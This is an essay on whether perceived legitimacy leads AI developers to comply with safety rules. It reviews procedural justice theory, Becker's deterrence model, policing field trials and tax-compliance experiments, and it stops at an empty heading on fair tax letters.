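# Does Perceived Legitimacy Make AI Developers Follow Safety Rules?

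## What does it mean to follow a rule because it is legitimate?

Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that the maker of a rule that binds them is entitled to make it, and that they ought to obey it. Psychologists, criminologists and political scientists study this belief because much obedience is hard to explain without it. Police officers cannot watch every driver, but most people follow most laws most of the time. Fear of punishment may be one reason. The American psychologist Tom Tyler has argued since the 1980s that many people obey because they think the authorities have a right to their obedience, and that they think so largely because the authorities treat them fairly.

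The same question arises for AI developers, meaning the companies, research groups and individuals that train, modify or release AI models. The rules include companies' public pledges, such as safety frameworks that describe how they will test for severe risks. They also include statutes, and codes of practice that add detail to a statute or take the place of one. Two other kinds are licences, which set the terms on which others may use or modify a model, and research norms, which are mostly unwritten expectations about what a responsible scientist builds, publishes or holds back.

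### Perceived and justified legitimacy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes two meanings of "legitimacy". The descriptive meaning concerns what people believe about an authority. It goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, who thought that people accept authority because of tradition, faith in a particular leader, or trust in legality. He also thought that a social order based on such beliefs is more stable than one based on self-interest or habit. The normative meaning concerns whether the authority is actually justified, which is a moral question that can't be settled by surveying people's beliefs.

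An authority can be morally legitimate without being seen as legitimate, and vice versa. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that the normal way to justify an authority is to show that people will act better on the reasons they already have if they follow its directives than if they work things out for themselves. Suppose a safety regulator saw every company's test results and knew better than any of them which tests catch dangerous behaviour. It might well meet Raz's standard even if every developer held it in contempt. Conversely, Bottoms and Tankebe (2012), in *Beyond Procedural Justice*, imagine a parliament that votes, with the majority's enthusiastic support, to kill an ethnic minority making up 1% of the population. That statute is legitimate on a purely descriptive account, which they take as a reason not to exclude the moral question from social science altogether.

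It is easy to slide between the meanings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads Raz as saying that a legitimate authority actually holds the right to rule. When Bottoms and Tankebe borrow Raz's scheme for criminology, an authority becomes legitimate once its audience accepts its claim to that right. For a question about conduct the second reading is the useful one, since managers act on what they think of a regulator whether or not they are right. (Whether a company, as opposed to the people in it, can hold such a belief is a problem of its own.)

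The political theorist David Beetham argued that even the descriptive concept of legitimacy must cover more than whether people approve. In his view, power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, including their beliefs about what makes any authority acceptable. For example, a developer might accept a safety code, then reject it on learning that a competitor drafted it. The developer would be applying a standard they already held, even though the code itself had not changed.

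### From fair procedure to compliance

Tyler's theory links the way an authority behaves to the way people respond, in four steps:

1. An authority makes and applies its rules by a fair procedure, and the people whom the rules bind notice.
2. Those people come to trust the authority and to see it as entitled to decide.
3. They feel a duty to follow its rules, including rules they would not have chosen.
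4. They comply, even where nobody is likely to catch them if they don't.

Researchers call the fairness in step 1 procedural justice, meaning how fairly an authority makes and applies a rule, whether or not the outcome suits the person concerned. A burglary victim can think the police handled the case fairly even if they never solve it. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, explain that step 1 leads to step 2 because people take fair treatment as a sign of their status as full members of the group the authority represents. The effect should therefore be weaker where people don't see the authority as theirs. In one experiment they describe, an experimenter wearing either a Berkeley or a Stanford sweater was rude to Berkeley students, and the students' self-esteem fell only when the sweater was Berkeley's.

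Step 3 is where legitimacy differs from simple approval. Someone who follows a rule because it is legitimate treats it as what Raz calls a pre-emptive reason, one that replaces their own judgment about whether to do what the rule requires. When a teacher sets homework, the students are supposed to do it because the teacher said so, without first deciding whether the exercise is worth an evening. Similarly, someone who follows a safety rule because it is legitimate may have an opinion about the rule, but doesn't act on the basis of that opinion.

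People can feel a duty to obey and still not comply. Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009), in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs*, separate steps 3 and 4 by calling the sense of obligation "value-based legitimacy" and actual compliance "behavioral legitimacy". Researchers often cannot tell steps 2 and 3 apart, because the most common survey measure of perceived legitimacy is a felt obligation to obey an authority's rules. The same answers are therefore used to measure both the supposed cause and its supposed effect. Bottoms and Tankebe object that obligation is not the same as legitimacy. Weber had already remarked that people may submit from self-interest, or from "weakness and helplessness because there is no acceptable alternative". A three-person start-up, for example, may report an obligation to obey its regulator only because it can't afford lawyers.

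Whether the chain holds in practice is a matter for evidence, starting with policing, where researchers have tested it most.

### What makes a procedure fair

The usual list of six elements of procedural justice comes from the psychologist Gerald Leventhal. Tyler, in *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988), used it in interviews with 652 people in Chicago who had recently dealt with the police or the courts. Makkai and Braithwaite, in *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance* (1996), adapted it to regulated organisations, which makes their version more useful here. They asked directors of Australian nursing homes about these elements, and government inspectors had rated the homes against 31 standards of care.

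| Element | Meaning | What the nursing-home directors had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | People can state their case before a decision, and the decision-maker considers it | Whether inspectors took notice of what they said |
| Consistency | Similar treatment for different people and at different times | Whether inspectors rated their home as they rated others |
| Impartiality | No favouritism or outside bias | Whether inspectors showed bias over race, sex, age or nationality |
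| Accuracy | Decisions that get the matter right | How many of the 31 ratings they agreed with |
| Correctability | A way to undo a mistaken or unfair decision | How hard it was to get a wrong rating changed |
| Respectful treatment | Regard for people's rights and dignity | Whether inspectors always respected their rights |

Leventhal called the first "representation" and the last "ethicality", and ethicality has never been very well defined. Tyler and Mentovich grouped politeness and respect for rights under fair treatment. Makkai and Braithwaite kept them separate, with some reason. An inspector can be courteous but disregard a company's right to reply, and directors' ratings of inspectors' courtesy correlated at only 0.17 with their ratings of inspectors' respect for rights.

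Voice, as the term is used here, requires control over the presentation of evidence and some sign that the decision-maker listened, but not control over the final decision. Research on voice began with John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, who distinguished these two kinds of control in the 1970s. Regulators often give no sign that they listened. In The Regulatory Review's *Creating Trusted Regulatory Policy*, E. Allan Lind and Christiane Arndt-Bascle cite a survey of rule-making in 34 countries and the European Commission. Most of the countries required public consultation, but regulators replied directly to commenters in only a minority. On the psychological account, consultation without a reply adds little to a regulator's legitimacy, because people respond to the fairness they perceive.

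The elements can also conflict. Tyler gives the example of criminal sentencing, where a judge who fits each sentence to the offender becomes more accurate but less consistent, because people who commit the same crime receive different sentences. An AI regulator would face the same conflict when choosing between one standard test for every model and a test designed for each model's risks.

### Deterrence, the rival account

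The economist Gary Becker offered an explanation of obedience that needs no belief about authority at all. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Let *Y* be the income from the offence, *p* the probability of conviction, *f* the punishment in money terms and *U* the person's utility function. The expected utility of offending is then

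*p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*).

For somebody indifferent to risk, utility is simply money, and the expression shrinks to *Y* − *pf*. Write *g* for the gain from violation, over and above what compliance would have brought, and the deterrence account becomes a single inequality. Comply when

*g* < *p* × *f*.

The right-hand side is the expected penalty. Suppose a company would earn $3 million by skipping a safety test and launching earlier, and the fine for skipping it is $20 million. If the regulator catches and fines one offender in ten, the expected penalty is $2 million, and the company gains by skipping the test. If it catches and fines one in five, the expected penalty is $4 million, and the company is better off running the test. Doubling the fine would raise the expected penalty just as much as doubling the odds of being fined, but Becker pointed out that the two changes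 are equivalent only for people who are indifferent to risk. People who like risk respond more to the odds, and people who dislike it respond more to the size of the punishment.

For businesses the calculation usually has more parts. Makkai and Braithwaite multiplied the chance of detection, the chance of punishment and the severity of the punishment, then added up the results for five sanctions ranging from a $2,000 fine to the loss of the home's licence. They were right to use the directors' own estimates, because deterrence also depends on what people believe. Managers who overestimate the risk of being caught and punished may obey a rule that hardly anybody enforces, and to an outsider they will seem to be acting from conscience rather than fear.

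Becker did not deny that conscience exists. His full model has a catch-all variable for everything besides *p* and *f*, including a person's willingness to break the law, and he allowed that more "law-abidingness", through education for instance, would reduce offences. So the two accounts fit into one inequality. Let *d* stand for the money value of every reason to comply other than the penalty. Comply when

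*g* < *pf* + *d*.

Compliance with a rule is voluntary when the expected penalty alone would not make it worthwhile, that is, when *g* is larger than *pf* but smaller than *pf* + *d*. Tyler's theory is that *d* is often large and that fair procedures raise it. The theory is hard to test because *d* includes much besides legitimacy.

### Motives that look like legitimacy

The motive most likely to be mistaken for legitimacy is agreement with what the rule requires. An engineer who thinks a safety test is sensible would run it even if no rule existed. Tyler recognised this early on and, as Bottoms and Tankebe recount, separated "personal morality" from legitimacy as reasons for obeying. Agreement depends on a rule's content, but if legitimacy is at work, *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) predicts that the rule's source matters independently of that content.

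Peer norms could also explain compliance, because people do what others in their position do. In a small field where researchers move between employers, knowing that everyone runs a certain test may influence developers more than any regulator does. Tyler and Mentovich note that strong community norms mattered for compliance with COVID-19 rules, particularly where trust in law was low.

Reputation works much as deterrence does, except that the punishment comes from customers, investors or prospective staff. It is better kept separate from *f* here, though some economists would include it, because a company can care a great deal about its reputation while having no respect for the regulator.

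Some companies also comply because they understand the rule and already have the people and equipment to meet it, so *g* is close to zero. Tyler and Mentovich similarly note that people drive on the correct side of the road because they have very little to gain from driving on the other. This kind of compliance is not evidence of respect for authority, nor is a breach evidence of defiance when the developer misread an unclear rule.

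People can cooperate readily even with an authority whose legitimacy they reject. According to Bottoms and Tankebe, residents of nationalist West Belfast in the 1980s saw the police as a biased force imposed by a quasi-colonial power, but they still reported burglaries to them because they needed to for their insurance.

### One safety test, six explanations

Suppose a company is about to launch a new model, but a rule requires it to finish a safety test first. The test will take two more weeks, and a competitor is close behind. The company finishes the test before launching.

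An observer who knows only that the company complied can't tell why, because each of the motives above predicts compliance. The managers may have feared a fine or thought the regulator had the right to require the test. They may have wanted the results for their own sake, followed industry custom, or worried about bad press. Or the test may already have been on the release checklist, and nobody thought about it.

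Telling the motives apart requires changing the circumstances and seeing whether the company still runs the test. The table shows each motive as if it were the only one.

| Motive | No inspector will check | Staff think the rule is pointless | Staff distrust the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of a penalty | Skips | Tests | Tests |
| Perceived legitimacy | Tests | Tests | Skips |
| Agreement with the rule | Tests | Skips | Tests |
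| Peer norms | Tests | Tests | Tests |
| Reputation | Tests | Tests | Tests |
| Knowledge and capacity | Tests | Tests | Tests |

Only legitimacy gives the pattern in the second row. The most telling single case combines the first two changes. If a company runs a test it considers useless when nobody will check, neither fear of penalties nor agreement with the rule explains why. If it then stops because it now believes the regulator favours some companies over others, although the rule and the penalties have not changed, legitimacy is the natural explanation.

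Identifying the last three motives requires other changes. If competitors openly drop the test and the company follows, it was probably complying because of peer norms. If it drops the test once it is sure that no customer or journalist could find out, it was protecting its reputation. If it stops when the test goes from two weeks to six months, it may have complied mainly because the test took little time.

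Real events seldom change one thing at a time. Companies that dislike a rule have an incentive to say they distrust the regulator that wrote it, and a regulator that writes bad rules will lose trust partly because of them. Distrust can also change the other side of the inequality. Managers who decide that a regulator is incompetent may lose their sense of duty towards it, but they may also conclude that it will never catch them. In that case *p* has fallen along with *d*, and the deterrence account predicts the skipped test just as well.

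## Does fair treatment by authorities make people obey the law?

Tyler's first large test of his theory was a telephone survey of a random sample of 1,575 Chicago residents in the spring of 1984. Each interview took about 25 minutes, and interviewers spoke to 804 of the residents again a year later. They asked how far people complied with everyday laws, how likely they thought punishment was, whether they thought breaking the law was morally wrong, and whether they felt obliged to obey it. Tyler reports in *Obeying the Law in America* (2001) that personal morality had the strongest influence on compliance, followed by legitimacy, with the perceived risk of punishment last.

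So the motive that mattered most in Chicago, personal morality, was not the focus of Tyler's theory. Hamilton (1991) explains in *Understanding Legal Compliance*, a review of Tyler's book on the study, that he concentrated on legitimacy because authorities can change it more readily than they can change people's morals. To find out how experience affects legitimacy, Tyler looked at the 652 people who had recently dealt with the police or the courts, and at 291 with such dealings in the second round. Their sense that the authorities had followed fair procedures affected their view of the authorities' legitimacy more than what they had gained or lost.

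Judges in Chicago's traffic court commonly dismissed the case of anyone who turned up in person, because they considered the trip punishment enough for a minor offence. Tyler found that these defendants were angry, even though they went home with no fine and no record, because they had wanted to present their evidence and get a decision on it.

Hamilton admired the study but warned that its statistical models "are theories, not facts", since other models might fit the same answers equally well. She thought the results from the repeat interviews, which had the smallest samples, most needed replication. She also thought repeat interviews were about the best method available, because nobody could ethically experiment on people's experiences with the police. Later researchers avoided the ethical problem by having officers treat randomly chosen people better than usual.

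### Two roadside trials

The first field trial of this kind took place in Queensland, Australia, where police set up roadblocks and breath-test drivers at random. Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues (2012), in *Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police*, randomly assigned 60 of these operations to either the usual routine or a script. The usual routine took about 20 seconds, and officers said little beyond how to blow into the breathalyser (Mazerolle, Antrobus and colleagues, *Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy*). Officers who followed the script greeted the driver, explained that the stop was random and talked about traffic deaths. They also asked for the driver's views on police priorities, handed over a community newsletter, and thanked the driver for something such as wearing a seatbelt.

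Drivers who got the script were 1.24 times as likely as the others to report that their views on drinking and driving had changed. Their satisfaction with the police was 0.18 standard deviations higher, and their reported compliance was 0.07 standard deviations higher. If the answers followed a bell curve, the compliance gap would put the average driver in the scripted group at about the 53rd percentile of the other group.

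That small effect was on "compliance" during the stop, while an officer was present. It was measured by drivers' own accounts, and few drivers returned the questionnaire. The theory is meant to explain whether people obey the law in everyday life, but nobody checked whether these drivers drove sober the following month. CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice database of what works in criminal justice, still rates the script "Promising".

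MacQueen and Bradford (2015), in *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters*, tried to repeat the result in Scotland. They sorted all 20 of the country's road policing units into matched pairs and assigned one unit in each pair to the new treatment. During a five-week road safety campaign over Christmas 2013, officers in those units worked from a checklist of messages about fairness and gave drivers a leaflet. Drivers' trust in the officers who stopped them and satisfaction with how those officers behaved both fell relative to the other units. The treatment had no significant effect on trust in the police generally or on legitimacy.

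The two trials differed in ways that probably matter. Scottish police are not allowed to breath-test at random, so their stops were longer and more varied than Queensland's. Many Scottish officers already explained the reason for a stop and tried to build rapport, so a checklist could add less and could perhaps make their stops worse. The national force was also only months old, formed by merging eight regional ones. MacQueen and Bradford's later presentation, *The Scottish Community Engagement Trial*, mentions problems with police culture and with "organizational justice", meaning how fairly the force treated its own officers.

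In *Procedural Justice Theory and the Black Box of Causality*, Pósch (2018) calls the Scottish result an implementation failure. That seems right as far as the psychological theory is concerned, because a treatment that makes people feel less fairly treated can't show whether feeling fairly treated raises legitimacy. The result is still discouraging for anyone hoping to apply the theory, since the police tried to be seen as fairer and were seen as less fair.

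### Less crime without more legitimacy

A more ambitious trial trained officers thoroughly and then measured crime. In *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022) selected 120 high-crime residential street segments, or hot spots, in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston. They randomly assigned half to each of two groups of officers. They had only 28 officers, whom they matched in pairs by background before assigning one of each pair to the training. The trained group spent 40 hours on listening to people, neutrality, respect and showing trustworthy motives. The other group got half a day on hot-spot tactics. Each group then patrolled its own hot spots for nine months.

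The training changed how officers behaved. Observers rode along on 129 shifts and scored 508 interactions without knowing which officers had received the training. The trained officers scored 0.39 standard deviations higher on procedural justice overall and were disrespectful much less often. They also made over 60% fewer arrests.

Recorded crime was 14% lower in the hot spots that the trained officers patrolled than in those the other officers patrolled, after adjusting for each hot spot's earlier crime. Hot spots in both groups averaged about 18 crime incidents in the six months before the trial. Over the nine months of the trial, the average was about 26 where the trained officers patrolled and 31 where the others did.

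If the theory is right, residents should have come to see the police as more legitimate in the process. Weisburd and colleagues surveyed residents before and after, and found no significant difference between the two groups of hot spots in perceived procedural justice or police legitimacy, either on the street or across the city. They conclude that their findings "do not support the overall process model of police legitimacy".

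Something other than legitimacy may therefore explain the fall in crime. For example, officers may have changed what they did as well as how they did it. Thacher (2019) insists on this distinction in *The Limits of Procedural Justice*, citing Milwaukee, where the police chief told officers to prefer warnings to tickets and arrests. Someone who gets a warning instead of an arrest has had a better outcome, however polite the officer was. Residents of the trained officers' hot spots were significantly less likely to think that the police harassed people or used too much force, but fewer arrests could explain this as easily as better manners.

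The fall in recorded crime might also partly reflect fewer arrests rather than less crime, since an arrest usually generates a crime report. Residents' calls to the police, which don't depend on officers' paperwork, fell by a smaller and statistically insignificant 9%. But the effect on recorded incidents was larger than average in Cambridge, where neither group made many arrests, so fewer arrests are unlikely to explain the whole fall.

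The survey could have missed a real change in legitimacy. The trained officers supplied only about half to three-fifths of police time at their hot spots, and residents also dealt with untrained officers who answered emergency calls. In Houston, the pandemic forced the researchers to do the second survey by telephone, and they got 109 responses, down from 277. The trial was also too small to reliably detect an effect below about 0.2 standard deviations.

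These are good reasons not to treat the trial as a refutation, but the same pattern appears elsewhere. *Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy* (Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) pooled earlier studies of police programmes that used fair and respectful dialogue. The programmes improved satisfaction, confidence, cooperation, compliance and perceived fairness. Legitimacy was the only outcome whose improvement was not statistically significant.

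The hot-spot result is also some evidence against a simple deterrence account, since arrests fell by more than half and crime did not go up. But both groups of officers spent similar amounts of time at their hot spots, and a visible patrol may deter people even without making arrests. None of these trials varied the penalty for breaking the law, so they can't show whether fairness works better than punishment.

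### How strongly the beliefs and the behaviour go together

Far more people have answered surveys than have taken part in trials. *Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law* (Walters and Bolger, 2018) combined 196 correlations from 64 studies, which covered 95 samples and about 112,000 people. Most of the studies measured beliefs and behaviour at the same time. Some followed the same people over time, which makes it easier to tell whether a belief came before the behaviour.

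| Relationship | Correlation, all studies | Correlation, longitudinal studies | Path coefficient, longitudinal studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived fairness and legitimacy | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Legitimacy and compliance | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Perceived fairness and compliance | 0.10 | 0.06 | −0.01 |

The last column comes from a path analysis, which estimates how much of a relationship remains once the third variable is held constant. In the longitudinal studies, perceived fairness had no detectable connection with compliance once legitimacy was held constant. Tyler's theory predicts this result if fairness increases compliance by making an authority seem legitimate. When Walters and Bolger included all the studies, a small direct connection of 0.05 remained.

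The high correlation between fairness and legitimacy is the best-known result in this field, but it also needs the most discounting, because the survey questions used to measure the two overlap. In Queensland, the questions about how fairly the officer had behaved included whether the officer seemed trustworthy. The studies in the meta-analysis generally defined legitimacy as feeling obliged to obey and trusting the legal system and its officials. Somebody who trusts the police will therefore score high on both scales, regardless of how the police behaved.

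Legitimacy's correlation with compliance is much smaller, but it is harder to dismiss as the result of asking the same question in two ways. It is small almost everywhere. Across the meta-analysis's 27 national samples from the European Social Survey, it ranges from −0.01 in Ukraine to 0.17 in Ireland and Spain. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one thing that the other can account for, so legitimacy accounts for about 2% of the variation in compliance using the pooled correlation of 0.14, and about 5% using the longitudinal one.

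Tyler argues that deterrence has at best a small influence on behaviour, and cites a review by the psychologist Robert MacCoun in which the perceived likelihood of punishment explained about 5% of the variation in drug use. By that standard, the influence of legitimacy is also small. The comparison is loose because the studies measured different offences in different ways, but it doesn't support the common claim that legitimacy influences behaviour much more than deterrence does.

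Tyler has also cited a 1997 study by the criminologist Raymond Paternoster and colleagues as evidence that fair treatment has lasting effects. Suspects in spouse-assault cases who felt the police had treated them fairly were more likely to obey the law over the next six months. Walters and Bolger report a sample of 825 suspects and a correlation of 0.08 for the study.

Legitimacy predicts compliance better in longitudinal studies than in studies that survey people only once. This is a little odd, since answers that people give at the same time usually agree more closely. Walters and Bolger take it as a sign that the relationship is robust. They also note that there were few longitudinal studies and some evidence that weak results had gone unpublished. Correcting for the missing results lowers the correlation from 0.23 to 0.19.

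### The dispute over causes

The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep have questioned most forcefully whether any of these relationships is causal. They argued in 2017 that researchers had not plausibly shown that fair treatment by the police makes people more law-abiding. *Procedural justice and legal compliance* (Nagin and Telep, 2020) reviewed the newer evidence and reached much the same conclusion. They think people's beliefs about the police build up over a lifetime from family, community, culture and history, so a few minutes with a courteous officer can do little to change them.

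If that is right, a single disposition might explain all the survey answers. Thacher gives the example of people who become strongly committed to social order when they are young. They tend to judge the police too favorably, and they also tend to obey the law. Perceived fairness would then correlate with compliance even if no police officer had ever influenced anyone.

Causation might also run from legitimacy to perceived fairness. People who already respect the police may excuse a brusque stop that people who despise the police would take as an insult. Walters found signs of this in an earlier study of young men with long records of delinquency. Their beliefs about the authorities' legitimacy at 18 predicted how fair they thought the authorities were at 19, but their perceptions of fairness at 18 did not predict their legitimacy beliefs a year later.

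Another problem is that surveys record how people remember being treated, which may differ greatly from how officers treated them. Thacher describes research by Robert Worden and Sarah McLean, who compared survey answers with video of the encounters and found that the answers were a poor guide to what the police had done. Fairness as scored by observers also affected trust much less than the outcome of the encounter did. A police force could therefore become much fairer without anyone thinking better of it, which is roughly what happened at the hot spots.

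In 2017 Tyler replied to what he took to be the main complaint, that nobody had run a randomised experiment showing that fair policing reduces crime. He argued that experiments in other areas of psychology support the theory indirectly. Thacher agrees that they do to some extent, but points out that police authority is usually weightier than other kinds and that people seldom meet the same officer twice, whereas employees deal with the same employer every day. (In this respect, a company that answers to one regulator year after year is more like an employee than like a driver at a roadblock.) Nagin and Telep say they object to the idea that brief encounters could change such deep-rooted beliefs, not to the lack of an experiment.

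I think Nagin and Telep have the better of this exchange as far as policing is concerned.

Indirect evidence shows that the theory could be true of the police, but trials that tested it directly have mostly not found the rise in legitimacy it predicts. Nagin and Telep still favour respectful policing, whether or not it reduces crime. They are most sceptical that legitimacy affects crimes such as assault and theft, because nearly everyone accepts that those should be illegal, whatever they think of the police. Their argument suggests that legitimacy could matter more where an act is wrong only because a rule forbids it, as with many licensing and testing requirements. Despite the dispute, Tyler and Mentovich restated the theory in 2023 with legitimacy still at its centre.

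### Newer tests

Two studies from 2025 address the causal question more directly. *The Process-Based Model of Policing Revisited* (2025) reports on three surveys of the same 617 people, most of whom lived in crime hot spots in Baltimore. The analysis used each person's earlier answers about fairness and obligation to predict their later answers about both. If fair treatment builds a sense of duty, people who thought the police were fair in one survey should have felt more obliged to obey them in the next, after accounting for how obliged they already felt. The study found little evidence of this. It found some evidence of the reverse, since a stronger sense of obligation in the second survey predicted higher ratings of fairness in the third, but obligation in the first survey did not predict fairness in the second.

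The null result in Baltimore isn't conclusive, because it comes from one city. Fairness also can't explain much change if adults' views of the police hardly change between surveys, and residents of high-crime streets may have firmer views than most. But the result is consistent with what Walters found among young offenders, and both studies suggest that surveys taken at a single point in time have made the effect of fairness on legitimacy look much stronger than it is.

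The other study, *Evaluating the causal mechanisms from procedural justice to police legitimacy and compliance* (2025), was an experiment in which a representative sample of 2,003 American adults each read one of 12 versions of a story about a traffic stop. The versions differed in how well the officer treated the driver, among other things. People who read about better treatment rated police legitimacy higher, but the treatment made no significant difference to whether they said they would comply.

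Even the effect on legitimacy is less certain than it looks. The researchers added placebo tests, which check whether a story changed beliefs it was supposed to leave alone, and asked people to explain their answers. Both revealed problems. For example, a reader who learns that an officer was rude may also infer that the stop was unjustified, in which case the experiment can't isolate the effect of rudeness.

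Pósch found more support for the theory when he reanalysed the Scottish trial and ran five experiments on people recruited online in the United States and Britain. He used statistical methods designed to separate the routes by which a cause has its effect. He concluded that most of the evidence agreed with the theory, and that a felt duty to obey was the part of legitimacy that affected compliance with the law. However, researchers can't randomly assign the beliefs that result from a treatment as easily as they can assign the treatment that people receive or read about. Pósch therefore had to assume that nothing unmeasured influences both those beliefs and compliance, which is close to the assumption that Nagin and Telep reject.

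Researchers also disagree about why fairness would matter. Tyler's explanation depends on people identifying with the group an authority represents. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of procedural justice and legitimacy in policing* (Chan, Bradford and Stott, 2023) combined 123 studies of about 201,000 people and found that this identification accounted for part of the correlation between fairness and legitimacy. In Pósch's experiments, identification did not explain the effect of fairness, but people's sense of their own power did.

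### How much of the chain holds

The link from legitimacy to compliance is the best supported. It is modest, but it appears in studies that measured the belief first and the behaviour afterwards. The link from perceived fairness to legitimacy is strong in one-time surveys but much weaker when researchers follow people over time, so a good part of it is probably not causal. Whether authorities can make people feel more fairly treated seems to depend on how they already treat them. Giving officers a script helped at a roadblock where stops lasted 20 seconds, but backfired among Scottish officers who were already talking to drivers.

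Even taken at face value, the chain as a whole is weak. Multiplying the two longitudinal path coefficients, 0.32 and 0.22, gives about 0.07. Someone who rates the authorities one standard deviation fairer than average would be expected to comply only about 0.07 standard deviations more, assuming both relationships are entirely causal.

These figures also come from a narrow group of people. The seven longitudinal samples that connect legitimacy with compliance in Walters and Bolger's analysis consist of children, prisoners, probationers, young offenders and Australians who had broken tax law, and none is a sample of organisations.

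## Do taxpayers respond more to fairness or to the threat of audit?

Tax offices are unusually well placed to find out why people obey, because they can send different letters to randomly chosen taxpayers and then check their own records to see who filed and who paid. Economists have run dozens of these trials. Many compare a threat with an appeal to people's sense of duty, which none of the policing trials did, and the threats have usually worked better. But very few of the tax trials tested fair procedure, and the main evidence that fairness matters to taxpayers comes from surveys.

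### Investors who refused to pay

During the 1990s, tens of thousands of Australians put money into mass-marketed schemes that brought them more than A$4 billion in tax deductions. Many bought the schemes from their own accountants as a legal way to pay less tax. In 1998 the Australian Taxation Office decided that people had joined mainly for the tax benefit, which the law did not allow. It cancelled deductions claimed up to six years earlier and told about 42,000 investors to repay the tax immediately, with interest and penalties. Three and a half years later, more than half had not agreed to settle.

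Murphy (2003), in *Who me?*, tried to find out why. She sent a questionnaire to 6,000 of the investors and got 2,292 usable replies. Their trust in the tax office averaged 2.40 on a five-point scale, against 3.03 among taxpayers in general, and 89% said that the office's decision to amend their tax returns had damaged their trust. Investors' views of how favourable the office's decisions were to them explained 12% of the variation in their resistance, and trust explained a further 23%. Trust depended more on whether investors thought the office had treated them fairly than on whether its decisions suited them. Trust still explained more of the resistance when Murphy used the size of each investor's debt to measure self-interest.

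These results fit Tyler's theory closely, but the study measured resistance by agreement with six statements about the tax office, not by refusal to pay. Someone who distrusts the office will probably agree with hostile statements about it, so the result has the same weakness as the policing surveys, in which questions about fairness and legitimacy overlapped. Investors who had already decided not to pay may also have told themselves afterwards that the office was unfair. Murphy tested for this with a statistical model and found that resistance had no significant effect on trust, but she acknowledged that surveying the same people twice would give clearer evidence.

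Murphy, Bradford and Jackson (2016), in *Motivating compliance behavior among offenders*, surveyed the same 359 tax offenders three times. Legitimacy and identification with the community both helped explain why offenders who felt fairly treated complied more, and identification was slightly more important. Offenders who thought punishment was likely complied slightly less. This design is better than the earlier study's, but the data still come from surveys.

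Fair treatment may matter most to people who think the law itself is wrong. *Nurturing regulatory compliance* reports this pattern in surveys about tax, social security and law enforcement. The scheme investors were in this group, since most believed they had done nothing illegal. If the pattern also holds for AI developers, fair procedures would help a regulator most when it enforces its least popular rules.

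### Trust and power

The slippery slope framework, a model from tax psychology that Erich Kirchler and colleagues proposed in 2008, allows for both fairness and fear. People comply voluntarily when they trust the tax authority, and under compulsion when they think it has the power to catch and fine them. When an authority has neither trust nor power, compliance slides towards zero, hence the name. In the inequality *g* < *pf* + *d*, power raises *pf* and trust raises *d*.

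*Trust and power as determinants of tax compliance across 44 nations* (Batrancea, Nichita and Olsen, 2019) tested the framework on 14,509 people. Participants said how they would behave in scenarios where the tax authority's trustworthiness and power varied. In countries with very different economies and political systems, both trust and power increased people's intention to comply and reduced their intention to evade.

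The result is impressively widespread, but it concerns what people say they would do in an imaginary situation, with none of their own money at stake. Their answers may also reflect what most people know they are supposed to say, that they would be more willing to pay an authority that deserves their trust. The study also takes as given a reputation that a real authority would have to earn.

### Threats, reminders and moral appeals

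In the mid-1990s, Minnesota ran some of the best-known early trials with real taxpayers. It sent some people letters that appealed to fairness or social norms, such as by saying that most taxpayers are honest. The economists Joel Slemrod, Marsha Blumenthal and Charles Christian found that these appeals had no detectable effect on compliance. The state told another group that it would closely examine their next returns. Those with low and middle incomes then reported more income, but those with high incomes reported less. One possible reason is that high earners with professional advisers treat an audit as a negotiation and open with a low offer. If so, the threat of an audit may affect a company with a legal department differently from most individuals.

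The Belgian trials were much larger. De Neve, Imbert and colleagues (2020), in *How to Improve Tax Compliance?*, ran four experiments on the tax administration's letters to every income taxpayer in the country. Simpler letters raised compliance substantially, and adding a warning about penalties raised it further. Moral appeals did not raise compliance and often reduced it.

Simplification was also cheap. J-PAL's *The Impact of Different Messaging Strategies on Tax Compliance in Belgium* puts the total cost at $83,486 and the extra tax that simplification could have raised at $18.4 million, or about $220 for every dollar spent. Many people who seem to be defying a tax office may not have understood what it was asking them to do.

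In an earlier version of the paper, De Neve and colleagues report that some of the Belgian moral appeals improved people's knowledge and appreciation of public services but did not make them more likely to comply.

Moral appeals worked less well in Belgium than they do on average. *Nudging for Tax Compliance* (Antinyan and Asatryan, 2024) combined the results of around 70 randomised trials. About a quarter of taxpayers complied without any message. A simple reminder raised that share by 2.7 percentage points. Adding a moral appeal to the reminder raised it by a further 1.4 points, while adding a threat instead raised it by a further 3.2.

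| Change to the letter | Motive it mainly works on | Average across trials | Belgium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder or simpler wording | Knowledge and capacity | 2.7 points, for a simple reminder | Substantial rise, for simpler wording |
| Threat of audit or penalty | Fear of a penalty | A further 3.2 points | A further rise |
| Moral appeal | Agreement with the rule, or peer norms | A further 1.4 points | No rise, and often a fall |

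On these averages, a threat adds more than twice as much as a moral appeal, but neither adds much. About 25 of every 100 taxpayers comply without a reminder, and about 31 comply after a reminder that includes a threat. Even these effects may be overstated. In a 2019 version of their analysis, Antinyan and Asatryan found that selective reporting had somewhat inflated the published effects, and that the effects were weaker in the long run.

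Most of the letter trials compare deterrence with personal morality and peer norms and leave out procedural justice, so their weak results for moral appeals are not evidence against Tyler's theory. A tax office that writes "your taxes pay for schools" gives people a reason to agree with the rule, but it does not give them a hearing, explain how it reached a decision about them or offer to correct its mistakes.

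### Letters written to be fair

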